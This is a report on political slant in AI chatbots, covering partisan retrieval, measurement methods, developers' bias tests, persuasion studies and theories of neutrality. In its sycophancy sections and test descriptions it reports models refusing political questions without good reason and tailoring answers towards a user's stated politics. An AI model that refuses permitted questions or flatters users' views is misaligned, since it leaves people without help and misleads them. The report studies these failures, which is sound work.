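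Retrieval can add partisan material to a reply even if the model and its instructions are balanced. In September 2026 NewsGuard, an organisation that rates the reliability of news sources, published an audit of seven chatbots' answers about the American midterm elections. Its analysts based their questions on recent stories from 12 partisan websites that look like independent local newspapers, six on each side. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the results: 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer mentioned that its source was partisan. The rates ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT.

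These percentages don't apply to election questions in general, because the analysts asked about subjects they knew the sites had covered. They also measured citations rather than slant, and most answers that cited a partisan site cited other sources too. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, which the analysts suggest may be because the left-leaning sites publish far more often. If so, publishing more brings more citations, and a party could gain an advantage without anyone at an AI company favouring it. The sites' owners deliberately slant their coverage and disguise it, and the search systems the companies choose let that slant through.

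Traditional search has similar problems. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters working with NewsGuard found that chatbots failed less often than search engines when asked about false claims. The AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search results did. Search users can at least see each site's name before reading what it says, whereas a chatbot may restate a partisan site's claims in its own neutral-sounding prose.

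### The person asking

A chatbot may also adjust its answer to the user's politics. *Poli-Bias* (2026) defines political sycophancy as a shift towards the user's stated political identity while the facts and the task stay the same. Its tests use the user's nationality as the identity and include a neutral persona as a control, because a model might change its answer in response to any personal details.

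Models' tendency to agree with users extends to politics. According to *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Wei and colleagues found that larger models and models trained to follow instructions were more sycophantic on subjective questions, including political ones that described the user as liberal or conservative. *Framing the Narrative* also tests political cues in a question's wording, such as loaded terms and slanted premises, as when someone asks why "job-killing wage mandates" remain popular.

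Fu and colleagues separated the effect of who users say they are from the effect of what they say they think. They wrote 450 short news items with evidence for both sides, such as one reporting that stricter air-quality rules had raised investment in renewable energy but also manufacturers' costs. Thirteen models commented on each item under four conditions: with no information about the user, with a description of the user's political type, with a first-person opinion, and with both. A panel of three LLMs, two of which were also among the thirteen models, scored each comment from −10 (left) to 10 (right), and the researchers measured

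shift = score with the information − score without it

Some models changed their answers more in response to opinions and others in response to identities, so a model that changes little with one may still change with the other. When a user supplied both, the shift was generally smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts. To respond to an identity alone, a model has to predict what people with that identity think, which Fu and colleagues describe as stereotyping.

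The set-up may exaggerate the effect. The system prompt asked each model for an opinion and gave the background of the user it was writing for, which could be read as a request to tailor the comment. A good adviser can explain a policy differently to a shop owner and a shop assistant without being biased, but tailoring becomes bias when it changes the balance of the evidence as well as the examples.

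Raters who prefer replies that agree with them can produce this leaning without the developer favouring any party, and its direction depends on the user. A model that told both conservatives and progressives they were right could still look balanced on average, if it moved equally far towards each, or on a test that revealed nothing about the user.

### A partisan direction in the activations

Researchers have used probes to look for the internal states behind partisan answers. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B while it processed 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, then trained probes on them to tell Republicans' tweets from Democrats'. In the 18th of the model's 32 layers, a single direction separated the two groups well. Given a random tweet from each party, the Republican one lay further along this direction about 94% of the time.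 When asked, the model named the right party only 64.4% of the time, so its activations contained more information about party than its answers did.

To find out whether the model used that information, Tam changed the activations x while it was writing. If w is the partisan direction, with length 1, the two main changes were in outline

x′ = x + α|x|w

x′ = x − (x·w)w

The first pushes the activations towards the Republican side if α is positive and towards the Democratic side if it is negative. The second removes the partisan component. Tam gave the model the opening "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would" and set α to 0.2 in each direction. When pushed to the left, the model cited the Economic Policy Institute as saying that the raise would benefit about 41 million workers. When pushed to the right, it cited the libertarian Cato Institute as saying that the raise would cost the average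 family about $1,200 a year. Stronger partisanship also led the model to make things up. On other prompts, it attributed statements to real politicians that Tam couldn't trace.

Tam illustrates the patterns with selected examples from 150 prompts but doesn't count how often each pattern occurred. Some of the examples don't fit, such as one where the model was pushed to the right but its answer still opposed repealing Obamacare. Another experiment on the same model does support the main finding. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that changing the output of 256 attention heads moved the model's political compass scores in the intended direction for all 11 wordings of the prompt.

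A model with such a direction would have a political leaning if its activations tended to sit on one side of it when nothing in the prompt called for that. The direction alone isn't a leaning, because a model trained to predict both parties' tweets needs to track which party is speaking, much as Othello-GPT has to track both players' discs. Training produced the direction without anyone designing it. Tam also suggests that models use this direction to represent their users, but the probe learned from people who wrote tweets rather than users. A direct test would be to reveal a user's politics, check whether the activations moved along the direction, and see whether blocking that movement stopped the sycophancy.

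Removing the partisan component didn't reliably make the model neutral. The model then completed the minimum-wage prompt with a fairly balanced sentence about gains for low-income workers and possible job losses, but it still gave "Medicare for All would" a conservative ending and "Repealing Obamacare would" a left-leaning one. Tam suggests that partisanship may take up more than one direction, that later layers may restore what the edit removed, or that the leaning may come from the training text or the raters and be spread throughout the weights, in which case deleting a single direction could never remove it.

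## How political slant is measured and what the tests find

Tam read a sentence about the minimum wage and judged whether it was balanced. To compare several models across many topics, researchers need a fixed set of prompts and a rule that turns thousands of answers into a number. The choice of prompts and the choice of rule can each change the result a great deal.

### Several scores from the same answers

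Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot contested political questions and collects 100 answers, of which 60 give both sides' arguments, 30 give only the left's and 10 give only the right's. The researcher could report that 60% of the answers are balanced, that the chatbot leans left by 20 percentage points (30% minus 10%), or that 75% of its one-sided answers favour the left (30 of 40). All three statements are correct, but they give very different impressions of the chatbot's slant.

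Averaging can lose even more information. If a left-only answer scores −1, a right-only answer +1 and a balanced one 0, this chatbot averages −0.2. Another chatbot that gave 60 left-only answers and 40 right-only ones would also average −0.2, even though none of its answers presented both sides.

Now suppose the researcher had asked 125 questions and the chatbot had refused 25 of them.

| | Refusals left out | Refusals counted as neutral |
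|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 60% | 68% |
| Left only | 30% | 24% |
| Right only | 10% | 8% |
| Lean to the left | 20 points | 16 points |

Counting refusals as neutral makes the chatbot look fairer without improving any of its answers, and a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score. It also hides which questions the chatbot refused. If all 25 were requests for the case against immigration, conservatives could reasonably say that the refusals were slanted too.

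### Questionnaires written for people

Many researchers have given language models the Political Compass test. It offers four answers to each statement, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral one. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 studies that gave LLMs the test and found that ten had told the models to pick one of the four answers.

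Röttger and colleagues then ran the test on ten models without that instruction. Five models gave at most one usable answer to the 62 statements, and even the most compliant model gave no usable answer to about a quarter of them. Of the 100 unusable replies the researchers read, 63 argued for both sides. Forcing models to choose therefore excludes balanced answers, which the test should count.

Small changes of wording also changed the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the researchers asked for its "thoughts", and disagreed when they asked for its "view". It gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements across ten rewordings of the request. Its overall position moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart.

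Finally, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model to take a clear stance in a blog post, opinion piece or similar text. GPT-3.5 reversed its usual multiple-choice answer on 19 statements and the Mistral model on 23, always from agreeing to disagreeing. This suggests that the format itself encourages agreement or disagreement. If so, a model's score depends partly on how many of the test's statements express left-wing views.

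*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a consistent way to compare many models, and cites work by David Rozado in which models leaned the same way on different questionnaires. Röttger's own results partly support this, because both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart however the researchers worded the request. So the test may be a fair guide to which way a model leans when it has to choose, but it doesn't reliably show how far the model leans or what users will read.

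It can also miss improvements. The website Tracking AI, run by Maxim Lott, gives chatbots the test every day. If a chatbot refuses a question ten times, the site records the refusal but scores the chatbot on the last answer it gave, so a chatbot that had learned not to take sides would keep its old score.

### Ratings by American readers

Another approach is to let readers decide what is slanted. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked 24 models questions on 30 political topics, such as whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. They then showed pairs of answers to 10,007 Americans and collected 180,126 judgements.

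The raters saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and one widely used model leaned left on 24 of the 30 topics. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, the models wrote more ambivalent answers and the raters saw less slant. The researchers doubt that the raters were mistaking facts for bias, because most of the topics were questions of values and Democrats and independents saw a slant too.

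Andrew Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did, but even Democrats saw it in three of five major models. Members of both parties thought answers without a slant were better than answers slanted towards their own side. This suggests that a chatbot doesn't have to flatter partisans to please them, at least when they compare answers in a survey.

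Readers can judge slant only against the politics they know. An answer that favours public health insurance may seem left-wing to an American and unremarkable to a Swede. Readers also can't notice the absence of an argument they have never heard, so a smooth answer that leaves out the other side's best point may seem neutral. The rankings also change quickly. In May 2025 Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reported that people saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted. In Hall's rerun late that summer, people saw Grok as the most slanted.

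### Developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias in late 2025. Each used an LLM as the grader, which made it cheap to score long, open-ended answers.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five versions run from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording, with a neutral version in the middle. On immigration, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative version starts by asserting that the country is being invaded. GPT-5 graded the replies from 0 (no bias) to 1, looking for five faults:

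- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the political stance in the user's question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another when the user hasn't asked for one side
- refusing a political question without good reason.

Because this test penalizes the second fault, amplification, it is better than most at detecting a model that agrees with everyone. Such a model loses marks whichever side it agrees with. The test also counts unjustified refusals as bias, so a model can't do well by refusing everything.

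The worst scores for OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Models did well on neutral or mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones. Charged liberal questions affected them more than charged conservative ones. The overall score measures the amount of bias, not its direction, so it can't be compared with a result such as "leans left on 24 of 30 topics".

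OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most of ChatGPT's responses presumably have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 100 were political (an invented figure), 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. The evaluation also excludes any slant from web search.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposite sides. A pair might ask for one persuasive essay in favour of Democratic health policies and another in favour of Republican ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies on whether they were equally helpful and well argued, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused.

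Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on the main measure, even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 at 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 at 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%, GPT-5 at 89% and Llama 4 at 66%. Anthropic treats the first four as about equal. The comparison wasn't on equal terms, because the Claude models had a system prompt with instructions to be balanced on political topics, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt.

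A model can score high for even-handedness without giving readers both sides, because it would do well on the main measure by writing an equally fierce essay for each party. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views more often than any other model tested, but did so in only 46% of its responses. Treating the parties equally is a reasonable standard for a writing assistant, but the measure doesn't show which way a model leans when a user asks an open question.

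Hall objects to companies letting their own models judge what counts as biased, because a model may be unable to detect biases it absorbed in training and the public is unlikely to trust the results. The scores show no crude favouritism, since Anthropic's grader rated two competitors' models above Claude. The choice of measure may matter more. Anthropic trains Claude to be even-handed and then measures even-handedness, so Claude would probably do worse on a test of something Anthropic hadn't aimed for.

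Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. In a similar test, human raters agreed with one another 85% of the time. But two models can agree because they make the same mistakes. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. Hall reports that LLMs' ratings of slant frequently differ from those of ordinary Americans.

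Graders sometimes disagree about what counts as fair treatment. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply said politely that the issue was complex but didn't do what the user had asked, while Claude, when grading, failed such pairs. The two graders differed most on Llama 4, so its low score depends partly on whether a reply that doesn't do the task counts as fair. Anthropic still included a section on political even-handedness in a 2026 model report.

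### Writing tasks before the Swedish election

People who use a chatbot for politics often ask it to write something rather than state its opinion. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, tested this kind of request before Sweden's election of September 2026. The researchers took 107 statements, mostly from online guides that match voters with parties. One was that Sweden should adopt the euro. They combined each statement with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, policy briefs and social media posts, and worded each task in a neutral, a favourable and an unfavourable way. Six models each received the resulting 24,717 prompts and together produced about 148,000 texts.

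Another LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into six categories: only for the proposal, mostly for, neutral, mostly against, only against, and refusal. The researchers turned the first five into scores from +2 to −2, left out refusals, and averaged the scores for each statement. For example, Grok's 77 texts on whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender included three refusals. The rest gave

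(11 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 25 × 0 − 17 × 1 − 20 × 2) / 74 = −0.46

so Grok leaned slightly against the proposal. The other five models averaged +0.83.

When the prompts were worded neutrally, most of GPT's texts were neutral on 77 of the 107 statements. On 50 statements, most of Grok's texts argued only for the proposal, as did most of DeepSeek's on 38. No model argued mainly against the proposal on any statement. This doesn't show that the models favour every proposal, because the paper's example of a neutral prompt is a request for an essay on *why* Sweden should adopt the euro, which already invites a favourable answer.

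The results on gender show how much wording can matter. The five models other than Grok favoured a third legal gender but also leaned towards repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, with an average of +0.79. These proposals are politically opposed, so the models were probably following the prompt more than any view about gender. Grok's scores are harder to explain this way, because it opposed the third gender and supported repeal, at +1.92. It was also more favourable than the others to deporting people for minor offences and to making health and school staff report undocumented migrants.

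To compare models with parties, Bruinsma and colleagues used the 97 statements on which all eight parliamentary parties had a position. If b is a model's score on a statement and p is the party's position, the distance between them is

D = (1/97) Σ |b − p|

Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that no single party benefited. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant. For Grok, the conservative Moderates were almost as close.

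The "closest party" is hard to interpret because this measure would assign one even to a model with no political lean. The voter guides record every party as agreeing or disagreeing, so p is always −2, −1, 1 or 2, never 0. If a model wrote only balanced texts, b would always be 0 and D would be the average strength of the party's positions. The model would then seem closest to whichever party gave the mildest answers. This could account for some of the Social Democrats' small lead, especially with GPT.

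Bruinsma and colleagues planned to have two people check 540 of Gemini's classifications, but they hadn't finished when they published, so the results depend on Gemini's accuracy. If Gemini misclassifies a certain kind of text, the study's large sample won't correct the error, because it will recur across thousands of texts. The prompts also included no earlier conversation, so the study doesn't cover how a chatbot writes for someone who has already revealed their politics.

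### How ChatGPT can look both balanced and one-sided

The *Washington Post* got a very different result in June 2026. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, asked several models questions from the study by Westwood and colleagues and told them to answer in no more than 30 words. He recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. It endorsed higher taxes on the wealthy, single-payer health care and abolishing the electoral college. Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers.

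OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings. Someone else could, and then changed the conditions one at a time. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports how often two models gave only the left's arguments:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| As the *Post* reported | 80% | 43.3% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62% | 16.7% |
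| Without any of the *Post*'s instructions | 34% | 9.3% |
| Also without "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The post excludes a question as fringe unless at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. One excluded question was whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. The *Post* scored an answer opposing conquest as left-leaning, though most Republicans presumably oppose conquest too.

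These results explain much of the contrast with Sweden. The Swedish study asked for pieces of writing and allowed up to 1,024 tokens, enough for several paragraphs, while the *Post* asked direct questions and allowed a sentence or two. Real parties had also disagreed about the Swedish statements during a campaign, whereas some of the *Post*'s questions offered a right-wing option that few people support. The issues, language and possibly the version of GPT differed as well.

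The word limit alone does not seem to explain the *Post*'s result. The invented minimum-wage reply at the start of this report covers both sides in 17 words, and Gemini usually covered both within the same limit. When GPT-5.5 gave only one side, it was nearly always the left's. The lopsided questions explain some of this, but probably not all. Short answers are therefore a useful test of which argument a model drops first, though they exaggerate how one-sided its longer answers are.

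The two studies also use different thresholds for slant. The Swedish grader labelled a text "mostly for" only if it overwhelmingly favoured the proposal, so a text that gave both sides but slightly favoured one would usually count as neutral. The LessWrong post had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 regrade the answers under stricter rules to detect such slight preferences. With the fringe questions excluded, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left's arguments, although only 21.1% failed to treat the right's arguments seriously. For Claude Opus 4.8, 29.5% showed such a preference. ChatGPT can thus present both sides most of the time and still tend to favour one.

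Grok's results vary even more from test to test:

| Test | What it judges | Result for Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Hall, late summer 2025 | How American readers see its answers | The most left-leaning of the major models |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Whether it helps both sides equally | 96% even-handed |
| Schaul, June 2026 | Which side's arguments it gives in 30 words | More right-leaning answers than any other model, but more left-only than right-only ones |
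| Bruinsma and colleagues, summer 2026 | The stance of its Swedish texts | More conservative than five other models on migration, crime and gender |

Grok's maker released new versions during this period, so some of the variation may reflect real changes. But the results are compatible even if nothing changed. A model could write equally good essays for both parties on request, lean left by default on most American questions, and still be to the right of its competitors on Swedish migration policy. NewsTimes' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes another study, by Forum AI, in which Grok's biased answers mainly favoured the right and those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini favoured the left. Claims that Grok leans left or right are too vague to test unless they specify the task, the country and the comparison.

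The evidence that large language models generally lean left in American English is fairly strong, because questionnaires, ordinary readers' judgments and short answers all show this lean and have different weaknesses. The evidence about the size of the lean is much weaker. For GPT-5.5 alone, the share of left-only answers ranged from 15.8% to 80%, depending on the instructions and the choice of questions.

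### Whether slanted answers move readers

A slant matters more if it changes what people think, and chatbots can persuade people when instructed to. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes a 2024 experiment in which more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that campaigned for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Harris voters who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards him on a 100-point scale, while talking with a chatbot that shared their views had little effect. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

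People's beliefs about a chatbot's politics also affect how much it persuades them. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. The conversation changed people's minds less if a short message had first warned them that the model was biased against their side. A reputation for bias protects people from slanted answers, but it also makes them less willing to accept a true correction.

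In these experiments the chatbot argued openly for a position, but people usually come across the slant that the tests measure while asking for something else. Bruinsma and colleagues cite two studies closer to that case, by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) and Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in which people wrote with the help of an opinionated AI assistant. The slanted suggestions shifted the writers' attitudes, sometimes without their noticing.

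Those assistants were probably more one-sided than an ordinary chatbot, so the findings don't show how much the slant in everyday answers matters. Chalmers University of Technology reports that Bruinsma's team wants to study how chatbots' answers affect the way people vote.

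## What political neutrality could mean and whether a model can have it

Anyone who measures political slant needs some idea of an unslanted answer. Anthropic's test rewards equal help for both parties, OpenAI's penalises five faults in individual answers, and Westwood and colleagues let readers judge. These standards differ partly because neutrality can concern a person's aims, the rules they follow, or the results.

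### Aim, procedure and effect

Philosophers first drew these distinctions for governments. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, quote John Rawls on neutrality of aim. A state with neutral aims does nothing intended to favour one "comprehensive doctrine" (a person's overall view of life and of right and wrong) over another. Neutrality of effect is more demanding because the state's actions must not help one doctrine more than another in practice. Rawls thought this impracticable because any lasting set of institutions makes some ways of life easier to sustain than others. Neutrality of procedure requires only that the rules treat the sides alike.

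Suppose people ask a chatbot, "Should the government tax carbon emissions?" In three invented cases, the answer passes some of these standards and fails others:

- The developers want only to inform people, and the chatbot gives each side's three best arguments equal space. Of 100 readers, 50 favoured the tax beforehand and 57 do afterwards. The answer is neutral in aim and procedure but not in effect.
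- An oil company notices that equal space for both sides reduces support for the tax, because readers conclude that nobody knows what to do. It tells its chatbot to give equal space for that reason. The procedure is neutral and the aim is not.
- Developers with no political aim train a chatbot on whatever text they have, and it gives four arguments for the tax and one against. The lopsided answer puts off as many readers as it persuades. The aim and the effect are neutral, but the procedure isn't.

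Fisher and colleagues also mention neutrality of justification, which they take from the philosophers Merrill and Weinstock. A rule is neutral in this sense if its justification doesn't depend on one idea of the good life being better than another. The rule "give both sides" would probably qualify if the reason for it was that people should make up their own minds, but not if the reason was that the truth usually lies in the middle, since that favours moderates.

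The philosopher Joseph Raz observed that neutrality can be a matter of degree. A chatbot that moves two readers in 100 towards supporting a tax is closer to neutrality of effect than one that moves seven, even if neither achieves it.

### The argument that full neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as impartiality, or not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Their argument that no AI system can fully achieve it runs roughly as follows:

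1. Every response takes some position. A moderate view is a political view too, and saying nothing helps whichever side is already stronger.
2. The ideal of neutrality itself depends on values such as tolerance and civility, so it favours people who hold them.
3. Nobody can establish that a response is neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden.
4. People select a model's training text and rate its replies, and their biases affect the result. Since models sample their words, even a model that was neutral on average could give a particular user a biased answer.
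5. So full neutrality is impossible, both in theory and with current technology.

A moderate opinion is still an opinion, but a chatbot can describe the positions of the left, the right and moderates without endorsing any of them. Silence does help the stronger side in some disputes, such as international conflicts, where Fisher and colleagues note that a neutral stance often benefits the stronger nation. The stance is then not neutral in its effect, but a country that stays out of a war for its own safety may still have no wish to see either side win.

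Neutrality is always relative to a dispute. An answer that sets out both sides of the carbon tax debate can be neutral about the tax, but it isn't neutral between people who want a debate and people who want to silence their opponents.

Being unable to verify that a model is neutral doesn't make neutrality impossible. A coin may be perfectly fair even if nobody has tossed it often enough to be sure. Researchers can measure some of a model's effects on people's views, at least over a short period, by asking for those views before and after a conversation.

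The technical premise is better supported. Studies of training text and human ratings give good reason to expect some slant in any model, and because models generate answers by sampling, a developer can't promise that every answer will be balanced.

These considerations support the narrower conclusion that no model can be neutral in every sense, on every dispute and in every answer. Fisher and colleagues come close to accepting this when they allow that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept the values behind it. This conclusion is enough to support their practical advice, which is to approximate neutrality and be open about the drawbacks.

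They don't think more neutrality is always better. Neutrality respects people's freedom to decide for themselves, and it makes sense where people can reasonably disagree. But some users want a model with opinions, and others may see enforced balance as censorship. Companies also have free speech rights.

### Eight approximations and their costs

Fisher and colleagues describe four ways to approximate neutrality in a single answer, three in a whole system and one across the range of available systems. The table applies them to the carbon tax question.

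| Level | Approximation | What the user gets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | No answer | Users may miss information they need, such as what their rights are |
| Answer | Avoidance | An explanation of what a carbon tax is | The question remains open, and the choice of facts can hint at an opinion |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | Every reasonable view of the tax | Answers get long, and someone must decide which views are reasonable |
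| Answer | Output transparency | A one-sided answer with a label admitting it | The answer can still mislead |
| System | Uniform neutrality | The same answer, whoever asks | The model can't adapt to the user |
| System | Reflective neutrality | An answer that leans the way the user does | The model reinforces what users already think |
| System | System transparency | A published account of the model's leanings | The leanings remain |
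| Range of systems | Neutrality through diversity | A choice of chatbots with different leanings | Users must know the leanings and reconcile contradictory answers |

Avoiding political positions is difficult because even a factual answer can seem to endorse one. If someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the model gives only the current share, 30%, the user may take that figure as a recommendation.

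Fisher and colleagues rated each approximation on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control. None satisfied all five. Uniform neutrality came closest, failing only on the user's control. Reflective neutrality and both kinds of transparency failed on fairness, which Fisher and colleagues define as impartial treatment of all viewpoints. Calling these three approximations of neutrality is odd, since even a newspaper column labelled "Opinion" still takes a side.

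Reflective neutrality, in which a chatbot leans the user's way, gets its name from therapists, who may repeat a patient's thought back without judging it. But the chatbot would also supply new arguments for the user's view, which a therapist repeating a thought doesn't do. In practice, reflective neutrality would be hard to distinguish from political sycophancy. It also conflicts with uniform neutrality, so a developer can't provide both on the same question.

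Transparency is more useful when it is detailed. Fisher and colleagues propose a "Political Nutrition Label" that would report a model's economic and social leanings separately, list possible sources of bias, and come in different versions for different countries and languages. Such a label would suit a model like Grok much better than a single score, because Grok's apparent leaning changes with the task and the country.

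When Fisher and colleagues wrote, most models leaned the same way, so users could not get neutrality from the range of systems available. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, thinks relying on a range of systems would be inadequate even if they varied more, because it directs people into congenial "filter bubbles". Any widely used chatbot will also get huge numbers of controversial questions that its designers never considered, about disputes in countries they know little about, so it needs a default way of answering them.

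### Equal approval from both sides

Jonathan Stray is a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, which published the proposal. He begins by rejecting neutrality of effect as a goal. Developers could train a model until talking to it left people's voting intentions unchanged on average, but that training would penalise every change of mind, including justified ones. The resulting model would act to keep people from changing their minds, and might withhold a good argument or misrepresent the evidence to do so.

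Stray discusses a 2024 experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues in which conversations with LLMs made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. The researchers had asked the models to include their own subjective thoughts but hadn't told them to persuade anyone. Stray doesn't treat the shift as proof of bias, since it may have been legitimate if good arguments caused it, though not if the models left out important information.

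His alternative is "maximum equal approval". Researchers show an answer to people on each side of a dispute and ask whether it fairly includes their view, among others. They don't ask whether it is the answer those people would have liked. The best answer is the one with the highest approval that is equal on all sides. With invented figures for three answers about the carbon tax:

| Answer | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Average |
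|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| B | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| C | 35% | 35% | 35% |

The rule selects B. It rejects A because the two sides approve of A at different rates, and C because both sides approve of B more often. A developer who trained a model to maximise average approval would get A instead, so ordinary training on ratings could produce a slant even if half the raters came from each side.

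Suppose a fourth answer got 70% approval on the left and 62% on the right. Both sides would prefer it to B, but a rule of strict equality would reject it. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously. This suggests a better rule, which is to take each answer's approval from the side that likes it less and choose the answer with the highest such figure. That rule would select the fourth answer, and it would still choose B from the original three.

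The proposal resembles Wikipedia's policy of writing articles so that the main parties to a dispute can agree that the text presents their views accurately. It works for any number of sides, and it gives a small group's approval the same weight as a large one's. Developers could train a model to predict approval instead of running a survey for every answer. On the most bitter disputes, approval may be low for any answer, since partisans tend to see even careful reporting as hostile. Stray suggests that the best answer to whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might satisfy only 20% of each side.

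A harder problem is that equal approval favors whichever side is more difficult to please. If many opponents of a carbon tax approved only of answers that described the causes of global warming as uncertain, aiming for equal approval would push answers toward that description. Stray replies that people who value accuracy will disapprove of an answer that omits evidence or is badly argued, so the selected answer will probably be rigorous. Whether it is depends on how much people value accuracy compared with seeing their side well represented, and partisans may not be good judges of accuracy or representation.

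Someone also has to decide which groups count as sides. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that have consequences for many people, but thinks it practical to survey perhaps only three to five groups. He acknowledges that an opponent could plant text in the training data to make a fringe view look popular.

*Politically Neutral AI* (2025) sets out a plan to test the idea on about 20 controversial American questions. The researchers would train a model on people's approval ratings and test it on new questions. They would also check whether people trusted its answers, and whether those who changed their minds moved towards the better-supported arguments. This last check matters most for the worry about accuracy, because high approval wouldn't make an answer good if it left people with more false beliefs.

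### When one side has the better evidence

Climate policy involves at least three kinds of question, which Stray's plan separates. Whether human activity is warming the planet is a factual question, and there is broad consensus on the answer. How much people today should sacrifice for future generations is a question of values. Whether to tax carbon is a policy question, which involves both facts and values. A chatbot can say plainly that emissions are warming the planet, estimate what a tax would achieve, explain how uncertain those estimates are, and present competing views about who should bear the cost.

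Someone who denies that humans are warming the planet will still find this answer slanted. But the procedure behind it can be neutral if the model applies the same rule when the evidence is inconvenient for the other side. For example, the model should tell a supporter of rent control that most economists expect the policy to reduce the supply of rented homes. A model that reported expert agreement only when it helped the left would fail this standard, even if every sentence it wrote was true.

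The opposite mistake is false balance, in which a model treats a weak claim as equal to a strong one. Fisher and colleagues point out that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so a model might have to include worse information to keep the sides equal. Such differences in quality also make slant tests harder to interpret, as they did with Fulay's truth-trained reward models.

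In *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, a post for the company Forum AI, Andrew Hall argues that a good model presents the strongest case for each side of a contested issue and is decisive when the evidence clearly points one way. Few people would object to that in general, but they disagree about which issues are contested and which have clear evidence. For example, the effect of minimum wages on jobs is a factual matter, but economists haven't settled it, and people on both sides sometimes talk as if they had.

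Researchers who design tests of neutrality also have to decide which questions a model should answer directly. Fisher and colleagues decided that a model should answer directly when asked about the rights in the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead gave several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers about these rights and avoided the question in another 16.7%, while GPT-4o answered directly 64.6% of the time. By the researchers' standard, Claude was too cautious. A government that rejects some of those rights would say that the standard took sides. Fisher and colleagues describe their choices of desired answers as subjective.

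Stray's rule uses a different cutoff, based mainly on how many people hold a view or are affected by it rather than on the evidence. He would normally leave out the case for a flat Earth because it would waste people's time. He would include it for a user who believed it, or if an important policy depended on it, in the hope that the arguments for a round Earth would prove more convincing. This treats people with respect, but it would also mean including a plainly false claim in every answer on a topic once enough people believed it.

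Hall thinks neither companies nor governments should make these decisions alone. AI companies have commercial and ideological biases and little expertise in political disputes, while a government that ruled on particular answers would be controlling information. He favours evaluations by independent experts from both parties, with their judgements used to train LLMs as judges. Forum AI is building such a system and Hall advises the company, so he has an interest in this conclusion. Someone must also choose the experts, and a panel with equal numbers from each party could still overlook the same things.

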